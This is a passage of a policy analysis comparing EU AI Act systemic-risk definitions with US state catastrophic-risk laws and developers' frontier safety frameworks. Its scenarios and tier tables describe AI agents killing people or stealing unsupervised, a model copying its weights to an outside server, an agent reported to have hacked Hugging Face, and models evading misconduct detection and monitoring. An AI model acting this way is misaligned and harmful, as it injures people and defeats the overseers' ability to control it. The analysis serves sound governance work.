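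The last row matters to anyone who plans to use an EU framework in the United States. Suppose a man tells an AI agent to fly explosive drones into a stadium and leaves it to work alone, and 60 people die. Under the state laws, this is murder without meaningful human oversight, so the risk of it can count as catastrophic. None of the Code's four categories clearly covers it, because the explosives are conventional, the agent did what its user wanted, and it neither hacked a computer nor manipulated anyone.

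The Act's own definition can still cover the drone attack as a threat to public security, and the Code names control of physical systems as a source of risk, so a careful provider would identify the attack as a risk. But a framework that covers only the named risks could pass a cursory EU review and still omit a risk that California requires it to address.

Some thefts may also not fit clearly into any of the EU's categories. An agent might steal $1.2 billion from a company by impersonating its directors in messages to junior clerks. If a criminal launched the agent and then stopped watching it, the theft would fit the state definition. It is not clearly a cyber offence, because the agent did not break into any system, and junior clerks may not be the kind of decision-makers that the manipulation category protects.

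A few risks could meet the state definition but fall outside the Act's. The most likely are risks from models that a company never places on the EU market, and risks that weaker models pose just as much. An attack that affected only the United States might also fall outside the Act's definition, but few large attacks would have no effect on the European market.

The EU's definition of systemic risk includes many risks that are not catastrophic. In *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law firm Goodwin notes that SB 53 targets catastrophes rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The EU's definition can cover all three if they are large enough and come from high-impact capabilities.

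The EU definition can also cover harm that builds up slowly. If 300 million people use a chatbot and it seriously worsens the mental health of one in every 100,000, it harms 3,000 people. Neither California's nor New York's law would count this as a catastrophic risk, because the harm comes from neither a single incident nor any conduct the laws list. Under the Code, the provider would have to consider it as a risk to public health. The provider might argue that simpler chatbots cause the same harm, and the Commission might reply that a frontier model makes the harm worse because it is better at holding a user's trust.

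### Six scenarios

Both the state laws and the Code require developers to assess harms that could happen, while reporting duties begin after an incident. The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

A single death is enough to require such a report, even if the model led to it only indirectly. If a user died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the provider thought it reasonably likely that the model had contributed, the provider would have to file the first report within 10 days. The death could be evidence of a systemic risk, but would not by itself amount to one.

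In each of the following invented scenarios, the model exceeds both compute thresholds and is on sale in the EU. The middle columns show whether the risk of each event, taken on its own, would meet the definitions. The last column shows when the first EU report would be due if the event happened.

| Scenario | Catastrophic risk in the states? | Systemic risk in the EU? | EU report due within |
|---|---|---|---|
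| **A model helps make a chemical weapon that kills 30 people** | No, too few casualties | Yes, chemical weapons | 10 days |
| **The same kind of attack kills 60 people** | Yes | Yes, chemical weapons | 10 days |
| **People use a model to direct a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion in property** | No, people are in charge | Yes, cyber offence | 5 days |
| **An unsupervised model carries out the same cyberattack** | Yes | Yes, cyber offence, and loss of control if nobody ordered it | 5 days |
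| **A model manipulates millions of voters before an election** | No, neither the harm nor the conduct fits | Yes, harmful manipulation | 15 days, if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights |
| **A model copies itself to an outside server and injures nobody** | No, the conduct fits but there is no harm | Yes, loss of control | 5 days |

A "yes" in the EU column means that the provider has to assess the risk, not that it broke the law or has to withdraw the model. For either cyberattack, the deadline falls to two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

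**The two chemical attacks** would look almost the same to a developer assessing its model before release. It can't know whether a future attacker will choose a half-empty room or a full one. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance per year that its model will provide decisive help with a chemical attack, and expects one such attack in five to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The state laws then concern a 0.2 percent chance:

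1% × 1/5 = 0.2%.

The EU definition covers the full 1 percent, including the smaller attacks. In practice, the developer would test for the same ability and use many of the same safeguards under both the EU and state definitions. An attack that killed 30 people would fall outside the state definition only if the developer could show that nothing worse was foreseeable, which would be very hard after such an attack.

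The two cyberattacks do the same damage but differ in whether a person supervised the model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* shortens California's condition to an "autonomous cyberattack", which is a fair summary if "autonomous" includes an agent that follows orders without supervision. A developer could not easily assess the risk of autonomous attacks separately, because a model skilled enough to run a $2 billion attack unaided could surely help people run one, and someone who gives it a target might or might not keep watching. The exclusion of supervised attacks matters more for models that are useful to hackers but can't yet complete an attack alone, which pose a systemic risk in the EU but perhaps no catastrophic cyber risk under the state laws.

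The laws differ most on **election manipulation**. The Code's definition refers to enabling the distortion of beliefs, so a model can pose a systemic risk even if the manipulation doesn't succeed. The provider therefore doesn't have to measure whether a campaign changed any votes, which is very difficult. But it still has to judge how much the model adds to what campaigners and propagandists could already do.

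**The model that copies itself** meets the EU definition because people may no longer be able to shut down every copy. The Code also treats a model removing its own weights from secure storage as a serious cybersecurity breach, which is why the deadline is five days.

A real incident in July 2026 resembles these scenarios. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The break-in caused no reported deaths and no known damage close to $1 billion, so it did not reach the thresholds in the state laws. In the EU, it is relevant to both cyber offence and loss of control, if the Act covers the model. The risk that a later agent will break into a hospital network or a power company could also count as catastrophic under the state laws.

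### What the Commission has added since the Code

The Commission does not appear to have published guidance that quantifies systemic harm. Its recent publications mostly concern how providers should manage and measure the risks.

The longest of them, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), appeared on 28 October. It interprets the part of the Code on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and its method may also be useful for interpreting the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The method considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding law, then the purpose of the provision. The last step would tend to favour a broad reading of the definition, particularly since the Code calls for "purposive interpretation".

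The European Commission says in an online answer about AI agents that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. It adds that providers must consider how people will use the model in agents when managing its risks. This makes it harder for a provider to assess only the model's chat responses and ignore what it can do with access to a web browser and a bank account.

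Evidence from actual use is also becoming more important. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed with the Code's signatories how such data could supplement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The data should help most in assessing risks from manipulation and to mental health, where laboratory tests are a poor substitute for millions of real conversations.

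Tests for the four named risks are still immature. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, proposes combining measures of a model's capabilities with safety benchmarks, and reserving the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models. It describes the existing safety benchmarks as still in development. A provider may therefore have to assess harmful manipulation without an accepted way to measure it.

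The AI Office may eventually make the definition clearer through enforcement. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Most questions will probably be settled less publicly. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office plans to continue its informal dialogues with providers and to use its formal powers when these are not enough. Competitors and the public may learn nothing from such a dialogue, even when the provider involved learns a lot.

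### Open definitions and numerical lines

An open definition can cover harms that legislators did not think of. If a provider finds that its shopping agents are colluding to raise prices across Europe, it has to consider whether this is a risk to economic security, even though the Act's definition does not mention price-fixing. Under the state laws, the same provider could check the list of conduct, find nothing that fits and consider the matter no further. The EU's Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

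Some harms also have no natural unit. Nobody knows how many manipulated voters are as bad as 50 deaths. A law could set a threshold for the size of a manipulation campaign, such as an attempt to influence a million people, and a supporter of numbers could argue that California's 50 is no less arbitrary. But that threshold would not measure how deceptive the campaign was or whether it persuaded anyone.

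Carey objects that the open definition leaves the difficult decisions to the companies that create the risk. He argues that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law, and that developers, as the main experts, may narrow the definition of systemic risk to what they can measure with technical tests. He cites as evidence a draft of the Code that moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

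The final Code partly meets this objection. Fundamental rights are now one of the five types of risk that every signatory's search must cover, and the AI Office receives a description of the results. But three of the four risks that a provider can't leave out concern weapons, hacking and control, which are easier to test for than discrimination. Carey's prediction has therefore partly come true, although the chairs would say this follows from the Act's focus on frontier capabilities.

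He also criticises the Act for regulating models much more heavily than the systems companies build on them, because harm often depends on both. The Code partly addresses this too, by directing providers to consider the software and tools around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee them, though they can't foresee everything that thousands of customers will build.

Uncertainty about the definition has more serious consequences for a company in Europe than it would in the United States. A signatory of the Code commits to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, and the Commission can fine providers that break the Act's rules. The state laws mainly require a developer to describe its approach and then follow it. Because the EU has both the stricter duty and the vaguer definition, there is good reason to want its definition to be more precise.

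An open definition also requires a regulator with enough experts to challenge a company's judgement. According to Stan, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The Code's chairs had endorsed a proposal for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. If the office has too few staff, it may in effect have to accept each provider's own view of what counts as systemic risk.

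Numerical thresholds make it easier to compare companies and to decide, after a disaster, whether it was large enough to count. They help much less beforehand, when developers write their frameworks. Casualty forecasts are too rough for a precise threshold to matter, and the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the state definition are as open to interpretation as anything in the EU's. A precise rule can also preserve a mistake. Carey recalls that the EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets to let small fish escape, until scientists began to doubt that catching the large ones was better for the stock.

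The Code lets providers estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", or as a percentage chance of a given amount of damage in euros. A provider that uses percentages can reuse much of the work for the state thresholds. The Code does not require providers to use the same scale, so one company could call a risk critical and another call the same risk moderate.

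## Harm definitions and capability thresholds in developers' published frameworks

The largest developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them, and each has since had to accommodate the legal definitions of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their older policies and published separate documents to comply with the laws, while Google and xAI each revised a single document. As a result, a company's best-known framework is sometimes not the one it wrote for legal compliance.

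### One document or two

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, uses the term catastrophic risk for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does not use any law's definition. According to a footnote, where laws such as SB 53 set specific thresholds, the company addresses them in "separate compliance frameworks".

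Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it said would serve that act and other legal requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it believes best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. In the policy, Anthropic writes that it wants to keep the document focused on the risks it prioritises most, and so does not "expand it to address every obligation we face".

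Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy cover different risks. According to the company's announcement, the framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, note that the February 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. Anthropic gave no reason in the policy, but they suggest that the company may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would be consistent with its own definition of the term. SB 53 covers the risk of a frontier model carrying out, unsupervised, a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion in property, even though such an attack is nowhere near an existential threat.

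The rewrite also made the voluntary policy less suitable for Europe. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters, and it no longer promises to follow its strictest recommendations unilaterally. But a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must still find its own model's risks acceptable before proceeding. Anthropic does not give this as a reason for separating the policy from its compliance framework, which came two months before the rewrite.

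OpenAI separated its documents in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its frontier AI framework under SB 53, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework. A vague passage in the public text therefore matters more in California. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

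Google has one document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 on 17 April. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI team member tentatively welcomes the use of a single document and calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's use of separate documents unnecessary. xAI (2026) also has a single framework, whose current version dates from 30 June.

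California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53. If the developer also has a separate voluntary policy, it can argue that the policy is not that framework and that the attorney general therefore cannot sue it for breaking the policy. The developer must still avoid materially false statements in both documents, because SB 53's ban on such statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

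The table compares the six documents from these four companies.

| Document | Harm, and any figure | Risk areas | Models covered | Laws named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026** | The most severe harms, such as existential threats; no general figure | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Anthropic's models, with no compute test | SB 53, as an example of a definition the policy does not adopt |
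| **Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, announced December 2025** | Catastrophic risk under SB 53 | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; sabotage and loss of control | Frontier models | SB 53 |
| **OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026** | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property loss from one incident | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control | California's frontier models and the EU's systemic-risk models | SB 53, the AI Act and the Code |
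| **OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025** | Severe harm: death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | OpenAI's models, with no compute test | None; it predates SB 53 |
| **Google, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026** | "Severe" harm and, a level below, "significant" harm; no figure | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Google's frontier models | None in its statement of scope |
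| **xAI, Frontier AI Framework, June 2026** | "Significant", "severe" or "systemic" harm; no figure in its risk definitions | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; manipulation; loss of control | xAI's frontier models, such as Grok | The AI Act and the Code |

Three other large companies leave manipulation off their lists. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published on 8 April 2026, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a broader and more rigorous version of the company's earlier framework. Microsoft and Amazon are among the twelve developers compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covers weapons, cyber operations and advanced autonomy, and Amazon's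 covers weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. Both frameworks are older than SB 53, so neither is good evidence of how the company now handles the law. Signatories of the Code must always assess manipulation, so none of these three lists would be enough for them.

OpenAI's stated coverage of internal models may be too narrow for SB 53. Its processes apply to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and gives the circumvention of oversight as one example. Another such risk would be an employee using an unreleased model to plan a nerve gas attack. Google addresses misuse by insiders directly, and judges that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now.

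### Two figures from 2025

Many discussions of these frameworks still quote OpenAI's and xAI's harm figures from 2025. OpenAI's was thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI's was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has kept its figure and added a lower one, while xAI has dropped its own.

The higher OpenAI figure comes from the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which counts grave injuries as well as deaths. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower figure and warns that the older document may define catastrophic risk differently. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the older definition's figures are 40 times the newer one's for people and 200 times for damage.

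OpenAI's newer wording resembles California's but refers to "greater than 50 fatalities", whereas the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, much as OpenAI's older definition does. An attack that killed 12 people and seriously injured 45 would meet the legal threshold but not the one in OpenAI's newer document. The omission probably has little legal effect, because the figure follows the word "including", and OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that its term "systemic" risk covers everything California calls catastrophic. But an employee who relies on the sentence containing the figure could easily apply too high a threshold.

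The sentence is also broader than the law in one respect, because it omits the statute's list of conduct. OpenAI includes most of that list in its risk categories. Its definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This covers an agent that commits such a crime on its user's instructions, which the Code's four categories can miss.

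xAI has changed its approach twice. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies with the Code, covered the xAI framework of August 2025, which contained the figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion. On 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) published a new version that stated its compliance with the act, included catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and promised quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 version takes its four risk areas and much of its vocabulary from the Code. Its passage on weapons speaks of people "seriously injuring people, property, or national security interests", with no number attached.

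SB 53 doesn't require a developer to repeat the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, so xAI did not breach the law by dropping it. xAI still has to manage every risk the definition covers, and its new categories cover most of them. Preventing "large-scale violence", for example, should include an unsupervised agent that kills people on its user's orders. An agent that steals $1.2 billion by impersonating company directors is harder to fit into the new categories. The December version would have covered that theft automatically if it met the statutory definition.

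### What developers must write about thresholds

Under the text of the state laws that AGORA reproduces, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may be "multiple-tiered". The developer must also describe how it applies safeguards in response to the assessment results, and how it reviews both the results and the safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. It doesn't have to publish a numerical threshold or say how much risk it would accept.

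The EU's Code asks for much more. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory must do the following for each systemic risk it identifies:

- define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached;
- describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached;
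- explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works, with a margin for error.

The Code requires signatories to define a tier that the model hasn't reached, because once a model has passed the top tier, developers can't use the scale to identify anything worse. Signatories can use other acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit a particular risk, except for the four risks that the Code names.

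The published frameworks don't all meet this description. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its manipulation work exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than tests before it. That may well be true, since propaganda depends on how people use a model over time, but manipulation is still one of the four named risks. OpenAI's longer framework for the EU may contain the missing tiers. Google publishes a threshold for manipulation, which it also labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result.

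xAI writes that when it decides whether to accept a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". Its account of the four risk areas defines no tiers. The same sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, where tiers do follow it. xAI also gives weapons, cyber offence and loss of control a subsection each on how it addresses them, but not manipulation.

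The simplest approach for a drafter is to write a framework to the Code's standard and use it in the states too. Measurable tiers with safeguards attached also satisfy the state provisions on defining and assessing thresholds, provided the tiers cover the kinds of conduct that only the state laws list.

### From a harm to a capability

A developer can't test a model directly for a harm such as "more than 50 casualties", so it has to work out which capabilities a model would need to contribute to that harm and test for those. Google says it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to contribute to harm through one of them.

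OpenAI's tiers show the kind of description that results. The table shortens them.

| Tier | Cyber offence | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Gives help similar to public resources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Gives little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
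| **2** | Removes the bottlenecks that limit small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Works about as well as a human expert; can reliably evade many ways of detecting misconduct |
| **3** | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs a novel attack from one broad instruction | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

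For weapons, tier 2 closely matches the state laws' definition. One of OpenAI's examples for that tier is information similar to what a person would get by talking to subject-matter experts, which is close to the statutory phrase "expert-level assistance". The match is looser for cyber offence. The state laws cover unsupervised attacks that destroy more than $1 billion in property, and the words "without human intervention" first appear in tier 3. But a model that automates whole attacks against reasonably defended targets is already at tier 2, and many companies that could lose $1 billion have only reasonable defences. A developer that used these tiers and reserved its strongest safeguards for tier 3 could therefore apply them after a model was already capable of the harm the state laws define.

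A threshold also needs a baseline, because "meaningful help" means help beyond what a person could get anyway. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its misuse thresholds with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon assumes access only to the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in these ways keeps it from rising each time a company releases a better model. The OpenAI and Google baselines also fit the state laws fairly well, because the laws' exclusion for public information does not count other companies' chatbots as public sources. Anthropic's baseline fits less well because it includes some chatbots.

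Developers often only imply the harm behind a capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons specifies events "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", a pandemic that killed millions. Its lower threshold, for known weapons, requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic (2026) revised the higher threshold in May to match the danger it has in mind more closely. The threshold now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who can currently do such work.

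The most exact numbers in these documents concern AI research, which the state laws do not list as a harm. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing the research. In the company's example, a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, so at double speed it would grow 81-fold, or two years' growth in one. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A company can count its researchers and measure its progress, but it has very little data on deaths from AI-assisted attacks.

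### Why the harm figure matters

Consider an illustration with an invented distribution of attacks. Suppose that the chance of an attack killing more than x people falls in proportion to x^-0.8, so that large attacks are rarer than small ones but not vanishingly rare. Attacks that kill more than 50 people are then

(1,000 / 50)^0.8 = 20^0.8 ≈ 11

times as common as attacks that kill more than 1,000. Out of every eleven attacks above the state laws' figure, about ten kill 1,000 people or fewer. A developer that plans only for thousands of deaths could miss most of the events that the state laws cover. So could one that uses OpenAI's older definition, although that also counts grave injuries. xAI's old figure of 100 would have missed fewer, because attacks above 50 deaths are only 1.7 times as common as attacks above 100.

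The result depends heavily on the exponent. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.8, attacks that kill more than 50 people are about 4.5 times as common as those that kill more than 1,000, and if it is 1.2, they are about 36 times as common. The calculation also ignores serious injuries, and counting them would put more attacks over the legal threshold.

The same distribution also provides a decent case for the higher figure. If no attack can kill more than a million people, attacks that kill more than 1,000 account for about 87 percent of deaths from attacks that kill more than 50. To save as many lives as it can, a company with a limited number of safety researchers might reasonably assign most of them to work on the largest attacks. The state laws don't forbid that, but they require a large developer to address the smaller attacks too.

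A defender of the older frameworks can also reply that a capability threshold may cover both small and large attacks. OpenAI tests whether a model can help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. The novice needs much the same help whether the attack kills 60 people or 6,000, because the toll depends on the weather, the crowd and the ventilation. If the developer strengthens its safeguards when the model can give that help, it reduces the risk of both.

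This reply works well for weapons that a novice could make in one form or another. It is weaker where a bigger harm takes more skill, as in cyberattacks, since shutting down one hospital is easier than shutting down a national grid. It also fails for conduct that no threshold covers, such as theft by an unsupervised agent. And the size of the harm can be the only difference between two thresholds, as it is for weapons in Google's framework. Both levels concern help to people with low to medium resources, but the lower refers to "significant but not severe harm" and the higher to harm "at severe scale". The GovAI post on version 3.1 objects that Google never explains the difference. A reader therefore can't tell whether an attack that killed 60 people would count as severe, significant or neither.

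The figure also matters after a model has crossed a threshold, when the developer decides how much risk it can accept. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a chemical attack and that 0.1 percent of them succeed without a model's help. One success in five kills more than 50 people. The developer is willing to accept one additional attack of that size per century, or 0.01 a year. The extra success rate that its model may give attackers is then

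0.01 / (100 × 1/5) = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points, which would raise the success rate from 0.1 to 0.15 percent. If the developer counts only attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, which are an eleventh as common, it can tolerate 0.55 percentage points and a success rate of 0.65 percent. The capability threshold could be the same in both cases, but the safeguards behind it would have to be eleven times as effective with the lower harm figure.

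Developers could not measure either success rate directly. By the usual statistical standards, a controlled trial would need about 80,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, and about 2,000 to detect a rise to 0.65 percent. No company could run such a trial with real nerve agents. Developers instead measure how well a model answers hard laboratory questions or completes parts of the task, and OpenAI calls these measures "proxies". A developer can use a harm figure to judge roughly how cautious to be, but can't derive a pass mark for such a test from it without many further assumptions about who would attack and how.

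### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

Google gives the most explicit acceptance rules. If a model has not reached any of Google's capability levels, the company considers the risk acceptable. If a model has reached a misuse level, Google releases it only after deciding that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For the higher levels, Google must support that decision with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. Google separately checks that it protects the model's weights well enough against theft.

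Google may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This is a sensible forecast, since a terrorist who can already get the help elsewhere gains little from a second source. But if two companies each cite the other's model, both can release a model that neither would have released alone. The argument also fits poorly with the state laws, whose test is whether the developer's own activity would materially contribute to the harm. Someone who used Google's model to make a weapon would have received material help from it even if a rival's model would have worked as well.

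OpenAI's rules depend more on judgement. The company releases a model only if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, and it records its reasoning and the conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because users may get more out of the model than testers did. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Ruling this out is getting harder. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automated research, but that the judgement required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

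A company has a financial reason to make that judgement in its own favour. According to Williams and Freund, one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Its solution was to loosen the link between thresholds and fixed safeguards, and to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund worry that without the implied promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. This approach is a difficulty for someone drafting under the EU's Code, because candidly reporting a high risk does not establish that the risk is acceptable.

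Meta bases its decisions on risk level. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version of the Muse Spark model with stronger reasoning. Meta ran a selection of its usual tests, chosen for their relevance to reasoning, and took into account the safeguards carried over from the original model. It concluded that this version was within its "moderate or lower risk" threshold when used inside Meta AI, the company's assistant. Because the finding depends on where people use the model, Meta would need a new finding before releasing the weights, since anyone could then remove most of the safeguards.

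Google, OpenAI and xAI set no maximum probability of harm in their rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. xAI refers to "acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, but describes them by listing factors to consider. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions while each complying with its own framework. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

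### How outside reviewers have judged the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, published several detailed comparisons in November 2025. They set requirements from the EU's Code beside the matching passages in the policies of eight American and Chinese companies. The comparisons show what each company has written down, but not whether its staff follow it. They also measure American frameworks against a European standard that some of them were not written to meet.

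Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that developers' thresholds were mostly qualitative. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two levels for each risk area, nearly all of them qualitative and with no clear link to particular tests or scores. Only the higher level for AI research had a more quantitative baseline. Google's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks were also qualitative. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) used the Code's rule on acceptable risk as its standard for assessing risk acceptance.

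Both companies have since revised or added to their frameworks, but the criticism about numbers still applies. OpenAI describes its 2026 cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify" what models can do, yet the tiers contain no quantities. The company says it decides in advance which test scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It does not publish those scores in the framework, so outsiders cannot check how demanding the procedure is.

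The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) used a review panel to grade companies on their overall safety. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. xAI's June 2026 framework follows the Code's terms more closely than Google's does, so its failing grade is a reason for caution about judging frameworks by their vocabulary. However, the grade covers much more than the framework and does not assess it separately.

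These reviews compare documents and practices. They do not estimate how many deaths a given threshold would prevent, so a developer cannot use their grades to choose between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 1,000. That choice would require a risk calculation covering the whole path from a model's ability to an attack and its casualties, like the invented one above but with evidence for each number. OpenAI writes that it already estimates the probability and severity of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. Its public framework omits these estimates, though they would show more about how the company sets its thresholds than the descriptions of its tiers do.

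## Writing one framework for several definitions

A developer can use one document for the EU's Code of Practice and all three state laws, since none of them requires a separate document or a particular title. But complying with one does not automatically count as complying with another, so drafters have to check the text against each. They also have to decide how many of the EU's requirements to repeat in a document that American attorneys general can enforce.

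### Whether a document written for one law satisfies another

All three state acts require a large frontier developer to publish a framework covering the same ten topics, so a developer can publish one framework for all three. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the acts similar enough to be a de facto national standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start with what they prepared for California or New York.

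None of the acts has a procedure for approving a framework in advance, so a developer can't rely on California's approval in New York. The California text that AGORA reproduces makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, and New York and Illinois have matching clauses. If New York's attorney general considers a framework too vague, the developer can't defend it on the grounds that nobody in California complained.

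The EU's Code doesn't recognise state frameworks either. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions, but a state statute isn't one. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could offer its California framework as part of its evidence of compliance, but would have to add the systemic risks that California's definition leaves out.

### The federal-equivalence clauses

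The California and New York acts each let a developer meet incident-reporting duties by following federal rules instead. The clauses cover only those duties, so they do not allow a single national framework.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rules, and does so, complies with "this section", meaning the section on incident reporting. The developer still needs a framework, because that duty is in a different section. New York's clause, in the New York State Senate's text, refers only to the subdivision on incident reports. The developer must also send the state a copy of each report it makes to federal authorities.

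Illinois goes further, because a developer that follows designated federal rules there complies with "this Act", which also contains the framework and audit duties. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reads the clause as covering both duties. But the federal rules must meet more conditions. Besides having equivalent incident reporting, they must require independent audits and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act.

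The Illinois General Assembly's list of conditions does not mention a framework. A federal law that required audits and incident reports but no framework might therefore free a developer from writing one for Illinois. Illinois could argue that the federal audits must be equivalent to its own, which check compliance with the framework section. The developer would still need a framework for California and New York, so the Illinois clause would save it little drafting.

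The states also have little to designate yet. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster wrote in September 2026. The firm thinks the clauses could help the state acts survive a future federal law, because a court is less likely to find a conflict if the state already accepts equivalent federal rules.

Developers should be careful about using these clauses, because breaking the designated federal rules violates the state act. A state can designate guidance as well as binding law, so a developer that opts into voluntary federal guidance could face state penalties for not following it.

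### How EU duties can become American promises

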